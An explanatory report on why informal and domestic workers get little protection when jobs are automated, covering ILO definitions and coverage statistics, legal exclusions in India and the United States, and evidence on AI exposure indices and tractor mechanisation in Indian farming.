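# Informal workers and automation: why they get little protection and what has worked

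## Who are informal and domestic workers, and what protects other workers when jobs are automated?

Informal workers earn a living outside the effective reach of labour law, taxation and social insurance. In most countries they include street vendors, many day labourers on building sites, women who sew garments at home for a contractor, and most of the people who clean, cook and look after children in other people's houses. The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) expects about 2.1 billion people to work informally in 2026 (UN News, 2026), well over half of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers.

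Displacement is the loss of paid work, hours or income because a machine or software does the task instead. In countries with developed labour law, displaced employees can usually count on some mix of notice, severance pay, unemployment benefit and retraining. Nearly all of this depends on a record, such as a contract, a payslip or a social insurance entry. Informal workers mostly have no such record, so a casual loader replaced by a machine can get nothing, even if a warehouse clerk replaced by the same machine gets several months' income.

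### What makes a job informal

International resolutions long used "informal sector", "informal employment" and "informal economy" in varying senses, and it was unclear whether a formal job could exist in the informal sector, according to *Informal Work and How to Measure It* (2024), a Global Labour University working paper. In October 2023 the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets the definitions that national statistical offices follow, unanimously adopted a new resolution to clarify these definitions.

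Under the 2023 standard, informal employment is work for pay or profit that labour law, tax rules or social protection do not effectively cover, in law or in practice. For example, a cook may be entitled to a pension under her country's labour code, but her job is informal if her employer has never registered her.

The informal sector consists of businesses, typically small and household-run, that produce for the market without formal recognition. WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for women in informal work, says it is a common misconception that informal employment exists only in this sector. A supermarket chain that pays its night cleaners off the books belongs to the formal sector, but the cleaners have informal jobs. A household that employs a nanny belongs to neither sector because it sells nothing, but the nanny's job is also informal if nobody declares it. A drive to register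 small businesses might therefore reach a market stall, but it would do nothing for the cleaners or the nanny.

The informal share of the world's workforce has barely changed in recent years. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* puts it at 57.8 per cent in 2024 and projects 57.7 per cent for 2026. Another 38 million people would still enter informal work because the workforce is growing. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly nine in ten workers are informal. The ILO's 2026 figures, as Macao News reported them, are 90.2 per cent in low-income countries and 83.4 per cent in lower-middle-income ones.

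### The main groups

Own-account workers are self-employed people with no regular employees, such as fruit sellers, rickshaw drivers, and farmers who work a small plot and sell part of the crop. Most are informal where registration is rare, but a registered plumber who pays tax and insurance contributions is not.

Employers hire casual workers by the day, shift or task, with no promise of more work. People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment* summarises an ILO analysis in which workers with unstable contracts, part-time jobs or too few hours were significantly more likely to hold informal jobs.

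Home-based workers produce goods or services for the market from their homes. Some work independently and sell what they make. Others assemble or sew for a contractor who supplies the materials and pays by the piece. These workers resemble what statisticians call dependent contractors, who are self-employed on paper but rely on one business for their work and its terms.

Platform workers, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, get work through a digital platform that matches them to jobs, sets prices or manages the work, whatever their legal status. In 2026 the ILO's member states adopted the first global convention on platform work (International Domestic Workers Federation, *114th International Labour Conference*, 2026).

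Unpaid family workers, whom the ILO calls contributing family workers, help on a relative's farm or in a relative's shop without a wage of their own. They make up 14.4 per cent of women's employment worldwide and 6.1 per cent of men's, according to Altiorem's *World of work series*, a summary of the ILO's 2026 trends report. If women hold about four in ten of the world's jobs, that is about 340 million people.

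These groups overlap, so adding them up would count some workers twice. A woman who finds cleaning jobs through an app is a platform worker by one definition and a domestic worker by another. IDWF's *Our Struggle Pays Off* (2025) argues that such women remain domestic workers and should keep the protection of the ILO's convention on domestic work. How they are classified can determine whether they have an employer at all.

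Domestic workers are people paid to work in or for a private household within an employment relationship. This definition follows the ILO's Convention No. 189 of 2011 and includes cleaners, cooks, nannies, gardeners, drivers and carers, whether they live with the family or come for a few hours. According to UN News' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026), ILO estimates published in October 2026 show that there were 80 million domestic workers in 2025, about 2.2 per cent of all employment. Of these, 66.5 million worked informally and 77.2 per cent were women.

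About half of all domestic workers, 40.2 million, are in Asia and the Pacific. Informality among domestic workers is highest in the Arab States, where it is close to universal, and in Africa, where the rate is 93.3 per cent. It is lowest in Europe and Central Asia, at more than one in three. The ILO (2021) estimated that domestic work made up a third of women's employment in the Arab States, 11.3 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 1.6 per cent in Europe and Central Asia.

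Domestic workers are poorly paid, earning on average 53.3 per cent of other employees' monthly wages, or 48.7 per cent if they are informal. Women in the sector earned 48 per cent and men 65.8 per cent, as Boada Mola (2026) reported for the news agency Prensa Latina in *Informalidad sigue muy extendida entre los trabajadores domésticos*. These monthly figures don't account for hours, which vary widely. While 35.2 per cent of domestic workers work at least 49 hours a week, many others have only a few scattered hours. Someone who works 60 hours a week for half the usual monthly wage is even further behind in hourly pay. Even if domestic workers had ordinary job-loss protection, low pay would limit what they received, because severance pay and insurance benefits usually rise with wages.

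### What a formal employee can draw on

Suppose a registered company installs sorting machines and no longer needs a packer who has worked there for eight years. What she can claim varies by country, and some countries offer only part of it, but the usual elements are these:

| Protection | Who pays | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before the decision is final | The employer, mainly in time and delay | Employee status, usually in a workplace with worker representatives |
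| Notice | The employer, as wages for the notice period or a payment in its place | An employment relationship with a known start date |
| Severance pay | The employer, or a fund that employers finance | Length of service and wage level |
| Unemployment insurance | Workers and employers through payroll contributions, sometimes with state money | A minimum period of contributions, and registration as a jobseeker |
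| Retraining | The state or the insurance fund, sometimes the employer | Usually registration as unemployed, often a current benefit claim |

Two ILO conventions, treaties that bind the states that ratify them, set out most of these protections. Convention No. 158 of 1982 covers dismissal. It requires employers planning dismissals for economic or technological reasons to inform and consult workers' representatives, and it gives dismissed workers a right to reasonable notice and to severance pay, unemployment benefit or some combination of the two. States may exclude people engaged casually for a short period. Convention No. 168 of 1988 covers unemployment. It requires states to coordinate unemployment benefits with employment services, vocational training and guidance, so that benefits help people return to suitable work as well as replace their income.

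Severance pay is the weakest protection for formal employees. It often arrives late or not at all, which the ILO's *Building Rights-Based Unemployment Protection Schemes* (2025) attributes to the whole cost falling on one employer, often when that employer is in trouble. The amount also does not depend on how long the worker then spends looking for a job. Yet many countries offer little else. By the ILO's count for 2023, 93 of 194 countries and territories had an unemployment protection scheme in law, and 80 of the other 101 relied on separation payments.

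### Social insurance and tax-financed benefits

Countries with unemployment schemes fund them through social insurance, general taxation, or both. Under social insurance, workers earn benefits through contributions, and people who keep their jobs pay for those who lose them. The contributions are usually a percentage of wages, which the employer deducts and passes on along with its own share. To claim, a worker must show that she or her employer contributed for a minimum period. A tax-financed benefit requires no record of contributions or past employment. The state may pay it to all residents without work or only to those whose means fall below a threshold.

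For informal workers, whether a scheme is funded by insurance contributions or by taxes matters more than almost any other feature. Of the 93 countries with unemployment protection, 87 use social insurance, alone or with a tax-financed benefit beside it. The other six, including Australia, New Zealand and Tunisia, rely on taxes without any insurance scheme. A few others, such as Chile and Jordan, make workers save in individual accounts for periods of unemployment. Savings accounts alone don't pool risk, and the people most likely to lose their jobs tend to have the least saved, which is why Chile adds a solidarity fund.

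Countries also tend to introduce unemployment protection late in their development. They usually start with work injuries, then add pensions, then sickness and maternity benefits. Old-age pensions based on social insurance exist in 153 countries. Unemployment insurance is harder to run because officials must check that claimants have lost their jobs and are looking for new ones, which is close to impossible where much work goes unrecorded. The ILO therefore advises countries with widespread informality to build the simpler branches first and use tax-financed support in the meantime.

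### Legal coverage, effective coverage and who actually gets a benefit

Legal coverage is the share of workers a law protects on paper, and effective coverage is the share who actually receive that protection. Among domestic workers, effective coverage is much lower. According to Disability Insider's *Only six per cent of domestic workers have comprehensive social protection*, which reported on an older ILO study, about half of domestic workers had no legal coverage for any social security benefit, and about one in five had coverage in practice. Only 6 per cent could draw on the full range of benefits, from medical care to unemployment benefit. Some of the gap exists because employers ignore the law. Labour law already covers one in three informal domestic workers whose employers don't comply with it, according to IDWF's *International Domestic Workers’ Day 2025* (2025).

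Unemployment protection as a whole has the same gap. On paper, 43.0 per cent of the world's labour force has contributory cover against job loss, and another 5.2 per cent has tax-financed cover. In 2023, 16.7 per cent of the world's unemployed received a cash benefit, which left more than 168 million people without one. Broken rules do not explain the whole difference, because the cover figures are shares of the labour force, while the benefit figure is a share of the unemployed, some of whom have never had a job or have used up their entitlement. Both cover and receipt are much lower in poorer countries. In high-income countries, mandatory schemes cover 80 per cent of the labour force, and 56.1 per cent of the unemployed receive a benefit. In lower-middle-income countries, the figures are about 24 per cent and 2.5 per cent. Low-income countries have no mandatory cover, and 0.2 per cent of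 their unemployed receive a benefit.

The ILO's regional estimates of the share of unemployed people receiving cash benefits are as follows:

| Region | 2015 (%) | 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Africa | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| – Northern Africa | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| – Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Americas | 14.3 | 21.0 |
| – Latin America and the Caribbean | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| – Northern America | 29.6 | 50.1 |
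| Arab States | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 9.1 | 12.8 |
| – Eastern Asia | 19.1 | 23.8 |
| – South-Eastern Asia and the Pacific | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| – Southern Asia | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| – Central and Western Asia | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| – Eastern Europe | 41.9 | 40.0 |
| – Northern, Southern and Western Europe | 57.5 | 70.3 |

The 2023 column is probably too high for some regions because it still includes the effects of emergency spending during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States, which paid out heavily in 2020 and 2021, accounts for much of the Northern American figure. The ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2020–22* gives a different world figure, 18.6 per cent, for 2020. The ILO has since changed its methods and revised its data, so the difference between 18.6 and 16.7 per cent is not evidence of a decline.

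Southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where informal work is the norm, are near the bottom of the table, and the true position there is worse than the percentages suggest. To count as unemployed, a person must be without work, available for it and looking for it, and few informal workers can afford to go without work for long. The ILO expects about 186 million people to be unemployed in 2026. Its estimate of the jobs gap, which includes everyone who wants a job and lacks one, whether or not they are looking, is 408 million. Even this wider measure leaves out a porter who loses his work to a conveyor belt and is selling phone cards by the roadside the next morning, because he counts as employed despite losing most of his income.

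## Why does labour law leave informal and domestic workers out?

Counting the porter as unemployed would not help him much, because no employer ever registered him. Workers like him go unregistered for five reasons: the way the law defines an employee, exemptions for homes and small firms, the cost of payroll contributions, weak inspection, and the politics of who benefits. Some economists add that many informal workers prefer to stay unregistered.

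### Rights depend on having a known employer

To claim severance pay, a worker has to show that she had an employment relationship, who the employer was and how long the job lasted. Courts and inspectors usually settle the first point by asking who controlled the work, who supplied the tools and whether the worker was paid at regular intervals. The ILO's Recommendation No. 198 of 2006 lists such indicators.

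An own-account worker has no employer. If a self-service machine takes a juice seller's customers, she loses her income, but nobody has dismissed her. A woman who sews shirt collars at home may work for a middleman who works for a factory. If the factory buys a collar-making machine, the middleman stops bringing her cloth, and he rarely owes her any notice. A cleaner who works for six households does have employers, but each household takes up so little of her week that it may not think of itself as one.

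Employers can also use paperwork to hide an employment relationship. *A New Federal Rule Will Further Undercut Home Care Workers’ Labor Rights* (2026), an article from the US care-workforce organisation PHI, describes home care agencies that make workers sign independent contractor agreements to get the job, although the workers have little say over their duties, hours or pay. These agencies can then charge clients less than their competitors because the workers pay the payroll taxes. The workers lose minimum wage and overtime rights, unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries. This is why the domestic workers' federation IDWF (2025) treats recognition of the employment relationship as the basis for everything else in labour law.

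### Exemptions for households, farms and small firms

Even when a worker clearly has an employer, the law may not apply to that kind of employer. Legislators have exempted small firms to spare them costs, and private homes partly because many people do not see them as workplaces. IDWF (2025) says that domestic work often does not count as "real work" because it happens inside a household.

India's four labour codes, in force since 21 November 2025, replaced 29 national laws and kept many size thresholds:

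| Protection in India's codes | Smallest workplace it generally covers |
|---|---|
| State health and sickness insurance | 10 employees (fewer in hazardous work) |
| Provident fund (retirement savings) | 20 employees |
| Pay during a temporary lay-off | 50 workers |
| Government permission before permanent job cuts | 300 workers, up from 100 |

The rule requiring permission to cut jobs applies to factories, mines and plantations. Under the old law, a factory with 200 workers needed approval to cut jobs when it installed new machines, but it no longer does. Smaller firms still owe a dismissed worker a month's notice and 15 days' pay for each year of service, but only after a year of continuous service, which the law generally counts as 240 days of work. Many casual workers never work that long for one employer. Domestic workers have no right to this notice or pay under the Industrial Relations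 Code, because it excludes domestic service from its definition of industry.

Supporters of the higher threshold argue that strict rules deter firms from growing and push work into the informal sector. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2004) found that Indian states that amended their labour law in workers' favour had lower output and employment in registered manufacturing, and higher output in unregistered manufacturing. Aditya Bhattacharjea (2006) argued that Besley and Burgess had misclassified several of the amendments, which leaves the size of the effect in doubt.

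Thresholds can also apply to hours. *The road to decent work for domestic workers*, by the ILO researchers Seiffarth, Bonnet and Hobden (2023), finds that in Europe and Central Asia and in the Americas, domestic workers who work fewer than 20 hours a week are more than twice as likely to be informal as those who work 40 to 44 hours. It attributes part of the difference to social security rules that require a minimum number of hours or days.

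### Payroll contributions make formal hiring more expensive

Social insurance takes its money from wages, so a job costs more once an employer declares it. The Mexican economist Santiago Levy made this central to his account of informality in *Good Intentions, Bad Outcomes* (2008), arguing that what matters is the gap between the cost of the contributions and what workers think the benefits are worth.

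Suppose a formal job pays 100 and contributions add 30, so the firm spends 130. The worker may value the benefits at only 10, because she doubts she will qualify for the pension or finds the insurance fund's clinics poor. The job is then worth 110 to her. If the firm pays her 115 off the books, it saves 15 and she gains 5. If the government then opens a free health scheme, worth 10 to her, for people outside social insurance, she gains 15 by staying informal. Levy concluded that Mexico was taxing formal jobs and subsidising informal ones, and proposed paying for basic social insurance for all workers from general taxes.

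The evidence that the mechanism exists is stronger than the evidence that its effect is large. Mexico introduced Seguro Popular, a free health insurance scheme of the kind Levy criticised, in different municipalities at different times, which allows a direct test. Oliver Azuara and Ioana Marinescu (2013) found no effect on informality overall. Mariano Bosch and Raymundo Campos-Vazquez (2014) found that the scheme reduced the number of registered employers and employees, but only among small and medium-sized firms.

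Studies of payroll taxes also differ. Jonathan Gruber (1997) found that after Chile cut them by about 25 percentage points in the 1980s, wages rose by the full amount and employment did not change. Adriana Kugler and Maurice Kugler (2009) found that a 10 per cent rise in payroll taxes in Colombia cut formal employment by 4 to 5 per cent. The minimum wage is one likely reason for the difference. Where it is high relative to earnings, employers can't pass the tax on through lower pay, so they hire fewer people or stop declaring them. This is most likely to happen to low earners, including most domestic workers.

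### Inspectors are few and homes are private

The ILO's customary benchmark is one labour inspector for every 10,000 workers in industrial economies and one for every 40,000 in the least developed countries, and many countries fall short of it. Households are especially hard to cover. An inspector who visited five homes a day, 250 days a year, would need 80 years to reach 100,000 households.

Where the law protects the home, labour inspectors typically need the occupant's consent or a court's permission to enter a private home, and a court often wants grounds for suspicion first, as the ILO's *Making decent work a reality for domestic workers* (2021) explains. That rules out most routine visits, which are how inspectors find violations that nobody has reported. A live-in worker has good reason not to report a violation, since she could lose her home along with her job.

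Some inspectorates check contracts and payment records, or interview the worker and the employer at the door, without entering the home. In Chile, employers can let the inspector in or bring the documents to the inspectorate. In Uruguay, inspectors visit several houses in the same area after a complaint, so that the employer can't tell who made it. These methods work best where a contract exists, and a household that has never declared its cleaner has no documents to bring.

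### Insiders benefit and outsiders are unorganised

Unions, employers' associations and governments negotiate most labour law and social insurance. Formal employees have reason to defend their severance pay and contribution-based benefits, and less reason to pay higher taxes so that others can have them. Economists call this the insider–outsider problem. In a well-known case, Spain in 1984 let firms use temporary contracts for ordinary jobs, with little or no severance pay, but left the dismissal rights of permanent employees unchanged. By the early 1990s about a third of Spanish employees had temporary contracts. Those workers were formal, but the reform followed the same pattern, preserving protection for workers represented in the negotiations and leaving those who weren't with less.

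Domestic workers have rarely had a say in labour law. Seiffarth and colleagues count a little over half a million of them, less than 1% of the total, in the International Domestic Workers Federation (IDWF), which has 78 affiliates in 61 countries. Some others belong to unions outside the federation. Long hours, frequent job changes and workplaces with a single employee make organising slow, and in many countries the law does not recognise domestic workers' right to organise or bargain. Employers' associations are even rarer than unions, so a union may have nobody to negotiate with. Households that hire low-paid domestic workers, including those of many politicians and officials, benefit from leaving the law as it is.

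Insiders sometimes support protection for outsiders. Trade unions at the ILO campaigned for the 2011 convention on domestic work. Domestic workers' organisations in Peru and Paraguay also helped persuade their governments to raise the minimum wage for domestic work to the national level.

### Why the United States left out farm and domestic workers in 1935

Historians have argued longest about the United States, where two 1935 laws shaped labour protection for decades. The Social Security Act created old-age and unemployment insurance, and the National Labor Relations Act gave private-sector workers the right to form unions and bargain. Both laws excluded farm and domestic workers.

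The political scientist Ira Katznelson argued in *When Affirmative Action Was White* (2005) that race was central to these exclusions. About 65 per cent of black workers fell outside old-age insurance, and in parts of the South the share was higher. Southern Democrats held key committee posts in Congress, and President Roosevelt needed their votes. Southern landowners depended on cheap black labour, and a federal pension or a union would have given workers some independence from them. The legal scholar Juan Perea made the same case about the labour relations law in *The Echoes of Slavery* (2011). He argued that "agricultural" and "domestic" served as race-neutral words for excluding black workers. Some of his clearest evidence comes from the debates over the 1938 minimum wage law, when a Florida congressman openly objected to paying black and white workers the same.

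Larry DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, rejected this account in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers from the 1935 Social Security Act* (2010). The Roosevelt administration's bill had included both groups. Treasury secretary Henry Morgenthau proposed dropping them, telling Congress that the government could not yet collect contributions from millions of farms and households. The Act also left out the self-employed, and about three-quarters of all the workers it excluded were white. DeWitt found no documents showing a racial motive.

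DeWitt has the better evidence on where the idea of excluding farm and domestic workers from old-age insurance came from. Collecting contributions from them was hard, and Britain also left out both groups when it widened unemployment insurance in 1920. His argument is weaker on why Congress accepted the exclusion so easily, because members who wanted it for racial reasons had no need to say so once the Treasury had offered another reason.

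The difficulty of collecting contributions cannot explain why the labour relations law left out farm and domestic workers, because the right to join a union requires no contributions. Race and the interests of Southern landowners explain that exclusion better, though the direct evidence from 1935 is thin and Perea relies on context. The exclusions also lasted for different lengths of time. Congress brought regularly employed farm and domestic workers into old-age insurance in 1950, which suggests that collection had become manageable. It did not pass a law extending federal unemployment insurance rules to them until 1976, and that law covered only employers who met certain thresholds. A household, for example, must pay at least $1,000 in wages in a quarter. Farm and domestic workers are still excluded from the National Labor Relations Act.

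### The US rule on home care workers

In 1974 Congress extended the minimum wage and overtime law to domestic workers, but excluded people who provide "companionship services" to those unable to care for themselves. It also denied live-in workers overtime, but not the minimum wage. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Addressing the FLSA’s Exemption of Employees* (2025) reports that regulations from 1975 let home care agencies use both exemptions, which they did for almost 40 years. The Supreme Court upheld the agencies' exemption in 2007. In 2013 the department limited the exemptions to households and narrowed the definition of companionship.

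On 2 July 2025 the department proposed returning to the 1975 rules, arguing that the 2013 rule misreads the law and makes care more expensive. Later that month it told its investigators to stop enforcing the 2013 rule (Bloomberg Law, *DOL Halts Enforcement of Home Care Minimum Wage, OT Protections*, 2025). The government's small-business office, which had complained since 2012 that the department underestimated the cost to small firms, backed the proposal (SBA Office of Advocacy, *Advocacy Supports DOL’s Rescission of Companion Care Rule*, 2025). The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organisation, told the department that the change would "turn back the clock 50 years" for millions of paid carers.

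The courts have left the 2013 rule standing. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $15 million judgment that the same department had won against the agency Americare, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOL’s $15 Million Victory in Home-Care Wage Case Survives Appeal* (2026). The case concerned unpaid overtime between 2018 and 2021, as Judge Stranch set out in *U.S. Dep’t of Labor v. Americare Healthcare Services*. The court held that Congress had given the department the power to remove the exemptions for agencies, but this does not settle whether the department can restore them. In July 2026, PHI's *Defend Labor Rights* (2026) still described the rollback as a proposal.

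The department went further with a separate rule, published on 23 November 2026, that sets a new test of who is an employee and who is an independent contractor. It takes effect on 22 January 2027. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), the test will help employers understand the difference, but PHI expects it to make misclassification easier. The test covers minimum wages, overtime and family leave. It does not directly remove unemployment insurance, because states decide who qualifies for that, but an agency that treats its carers as contractors normally stops paying for it too.

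Neither side's argument in the 1935 dispute quite fits the present one. Agencies already run payrolls, so Morgenthau's problem does not arise, and the department now defends the exemption by citing the cost of care. But women and people of colour are still overrepresented in home care, and they would again bear the cost of the exemption.

### Are workers excluded, or do they choose to stay out?

Economists who study developing countries disagree about how far the law shuts informal workers out, and the answer affects what a government could do for people who lose work to machines.

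The World Bank's *Informality: Exit and Exclusion* (2007), by Guillermo Perry and colleagues, found that most of the self-employed in Latin America seemed to have chosen their work, for independence or better earnings, or because they placed little value on the benefits they gave up. Most informal employees seemed to want a formal job but be unable to get one.

In *Informality and Development* (2014), Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer found that informal firms produce about 15 per cent as much value per worker as formal ones, and that about nine in ten formal firms registered from the start. They argue that most informal firms are too unproductive to survive if they paid taxes and followed labour law. In their view, informal firms do not grow into formal ones, and better-run formal firms replace them as a country gets richer.

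Gabriel Ulyssea's *Firms, Informality, and Development* (2018) put these explanations into one model and fitted it to Brazilian data. He estimated that about 9 per cent of informal firms would register and do well if registration were cheaper. Another 42 per cent were productive enough to survive as formal firms but earned more by staying informal. The remaining firms, about 49 per cent, could not survive if they complied. He also separated firms that do not register from registered firms that hire some workers off the books. A policy can reduce one kind of informality and increase the other. Cheaper registration, for example, can bring in small firms that then hire their staff informally.

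Data on pay and job changes can help show whether workers are excluded from formal jobs or choose informal work. If they are excluded, informal employees should earn less than similar formal employees and take formal jobs when they open up. If they choose informal work, many should turn such jobs down, and people who leave formal work for self-employment should often be better off.

Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff (2013) offered informal firms in Sri Lanka information about registering and paid the cost, and almost none registered. When the researchers added a payment of about two months' typical profit, half did. So most firms saw little benefit in being formal, and the fee was not what kept them out. In the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte, Gustavo Henrique de Andrade, Miriam Bruhn and David McKenzie (2014) found that free registration had no positive effect, while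 an actual visit from an inspector raised the chance of registering by 21 to 27 percentage points. Some firms could therefore afford to comply and did so when pressed, as Ulyssea's estimates would suggest, but most of the inspected firms still did not register.

Each explanation probably holds for a different group. Enforcement can help an off-the-books night cleaner at a supermarket, because her employer can pay. It would do little for the assistant in a roadside workshop that earns barely enough to feed its owner, because the workshop could not pay severance. He would need a benefit that does not come from his employer. The juice seller may have good reasons for working for herself, but she still loses her income when her customers leave.

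### Domestic workers: missing law or broken law?

Firm productivity explains little about domestic workers' lack of protection, because most of them work for households that sell nothing. For domestic workers, the ILO has measured a simpler division, between those the law does not cover and those whose employers ignore it.

Of the 61.4 million informal domestic workers in 2019, 40.7 million, or 66 per cent, were informal because labour and social security laws excluded them, according to Seiffarth and colleagues. The other 20.7 million had full legal coverage, but their employers had not registered them or were not paying contributions. Another 14.2 million domestic workers were formal.

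The balance varies a great deal by region. Gaps in the law account for 96 per cent of informal domestic workers in the Arab States, 86 per cent in Asia and the Pacific and 61 per cent in Africa. In Latin America and in Europe and Central Asia, nearly every domestic worker has some legal coverage, and most were informal anyway:

| Region | Covered in law by at least one branch of social security, 2020 (%) | In informal employment, 2019 (%) |
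|---|---|---|
| World | 49.9 | 81.2 |
| Africa | 63.4 | 91.6 |
| Arab States | 3.8 | 99.7 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 27.9 | 84.3 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 98.2 | 66.9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 97.1 | 72.3 |

Of the 108 countries the ILO reviewed, 95 recognise domestic work in their labour laws in some way, but 36.1 per cent of domestic workers still have no labour law protection, because some of the countries that exclude them have very large numbers of them. The 66 per cent figure may also understate the problem with the law, because the ILO could not measure whether legal protection was adequate. In Africa, for example, 53 per cent of the domestic workers who have a right to a minimum wage are entitled only to a lower one than other employees.

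The ILO's 2025 estimates, as reported by UN News, include no updated split between the two causes. *We Care for the World. Who Cares for Us?* (IDWF, 2026) gives the informal share as 83.1 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent in the older estimates for 2019. More than half of the countries with comparable data have reduced informality among domestic workers since 2019, so the higher share need not mean that informality is growing within countries. Africa, where the rate is well above the world average, accounts for 4.2 million of the 4.4 million domestic workers added worldwide, which raises the average slightly. The two sets of estimates may also not be fully comparable, since the new rate for Europe and Central Asia is just over one in three, far below the 66.9 per cent in the table.

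For domestic workers who lose their jobs, the most important gap is in unemployment benefit, the branch of social security that the law least often extends to them. Only 28.6 per cent had a legal right to it in 2020, compared with 45.4 per cent for pensions. Many domestic workers lost their jobs that year. In a review of 20 countries, the number of domestic workers fell between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020 by about 5 to 20 per cent in most of the European countries, by 25 to 50 per cent in much of the Americas, and by more than 70 per cent in Peru.

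## How does automation affect informal workers?

Automation can reduce informal workers' income directly, by doing their tasks, as when a conveyor belt replaces a porter. It can also reduce their income indirectly, when a formal employer such as a bank or car plant automates and cuts staff. Some of those who lose their jobs turn to street selling or driving, where they compete for customers with the people already in those trades.

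Most published estimates of AI's effect on jobs concern office tasks. Few informal workers do these tasks, so the estimates are a poor guide to how automation will affect them. Studies of tractors, online freelancing and factory robots are better evidence, because researchers could observe what happened to people's work.

### How many jobs could generative AI take over?

Exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's tasks a technology could do or assist, not a forecast of job loss. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or computer code) could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and assist workers in another 16.2 per cent. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2 per cent of jobs.

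Researchers build such estimates by listing the tasks in each occupation, having experts or a language model score how well AI could do each task, and averaging the scores for the occupation. Then they count how many people in each country work in that occupation. The Bank adapted its figures from an index used in *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026). This study by ILO and World Bank researchers applied the index to 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers.

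That index scores nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official job classification, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI modelling. A job counts as open to automation if nearly all its tasks score high, and as one that AI could assist if the scores are mixed because AI could do only some of them. About 8 per cent of jobs worldwide fall into the first group and 17 per cent into the second. Together, the two groups make up about 32 per cent of jobs in high-income countries and 15 per cent in low-income ones, which have fewer clerks, accountants and call-centre staff.

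Informal workers are less exposed to automation than formal ones. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) reviewed the Latin American research in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* and found this pattern in every study. Generative AI puts 2 to 5 per cent of jobs in the region at serious risk of automation.

Gmyrek and colleagues argue that the figures for poor countries should be adjusted, partly because of limited internet access. In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed to AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs are online. Shop assistants could use AI to track stock or answer customers, but only 4.3 per cent of those in Guinea-Bissau have internet access, compared with nearly all in Poland. Even in poor countries, most of the clerks whom AI could replace are already online. Poor countries may therefore lose office jobs before their shopkeepers can benefit from AI.

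An index built on Polish tasks overstates what generative AI would change in, say, Ethiopia, because people with the same job title do different work in different countries. Skills surveys from 46 countries show that workers in poorer countries do much less analysis and complex reading than workers in the same occupation elsewhere.

### What the AI indices leave out

Indices of exposure to generative AI do not cover robots, tractors, sorting machines or self-driving cars. Gmyrek and colleagues place many vehicle drivers in the group that AI could assist, presumably because software can plan routes and answer customers, but their score does not account for driverless cars.

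Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tried to cover every kind of automation in *Global Automation Atlas*. They had a language model judge whether existing technology could take over a meaningful part of the labour in each of 18,797 tasks, under local conditions in each of 124 economies. The tasks came from a US government database of occupations. In low-income countries, 43.2 per cent of the tasks were open to automation by US standards but not under local conditions.

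| Estimate | What it counts | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Jobs that generative AI could automate | 4.5% (low- and middle-income countries) | 14.2% (high-income countries) |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Jobs that generative AI could automate or assist | About 15% (low-income countries) | About 32% (high-income countries) |
| Garg and colleagues | Tasks that any existing technology could partly take over | 3.3% (South Sudan) | 61.6% (China) |

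The last row is not comparable with the others because it counts tasks instead of jobs, and it gives a task that few people do the same weight as one that millions do.

The *Atlas* is more useful for comparing types of technology. In low-income countries, more than half of the exposed tasks could be automated with ordinary rule-based software, and only about 5 per cent with machines that do physical work. In high-income countries, the physical share is about 25 per cent. Capital is scarce and labour is cheap in poor countries, so buying a machine that could do the job often makes no sense. The *Atlas* scores also improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries that Garg and colleagues held back for testing. But that test used data on firms, so it doesn't show how good the scores are for street traders or day labourers.

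Countries with more informal work have fewer tasks exposed to automation, but in a larger share of those tasks the technology would replace workers rather than help them. Among countries with similar incomes, that share is smaller where informal work is more common. Poverty, rather than informality itself, seems to explain why automation in these countries leans towards replacing workers.

The World Bank also modelled what would happen if AI spread to manual work. In its moderate scenario, the Bank assumes that 2.5 per cent of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and a quarter of jobs in developing countries are exposed by 2035. In its advanced scenario, it assumes a rate of 10 per cent a year, and more than half of jobs are exposed, including many in farming and manufacturing. The Bank concludes that the speed of adoption will matter more than technical progress, but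 it measures adoption by the share of people who use ChatGPT, while the price of the machine matters more for a porter or a harvest worker.

### Tractors and women's farm work in India

The clearest evidence of direct displacement comes from Indian farms, where much of the hired labour is casual. India had about 1 million tractors in 1990, 2 million in 2000 and 6 million in 2011, according to Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan (2024). Women's share of the farm workforce fell from 39 per cent in 1999 to 27 per cent in 2011.

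Those two trends alone prove little, since Indian women could have left farm work for other reasons, such as rising family incomes. *Gender and mechanization* (Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan, 2023) used differences in soil to isolate the effect of the machines. Loamy soil suits deep tillage better than clay does, so farmers on loamy land had more reason to use tractor-drawn equipment. Farmers did not choose their soil, so comparing areas with more and less loam is a fairer test than comparing farmers who bought equipment with those who didn't.

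A 10 per cent increase in mechanised tilling reduced the use of women's labour on farms by 5 per cent, and men's by much less. Women did not make up the loss with more work outside farming. An earlier version of the study, *Gendering Technological Change* (2020), estimated that mechanised tilling reduced women's farm labour by more than 22 per cent between 1999 and 2011.

Men usually tilled and women often weeded. Deep tillage leaves fewer weeds to pull, so a woman could lose her season's weeding when a machine took over tilling, a job she had never done. Estimates that score each task separately would not count this loss because no one had automated weeding.

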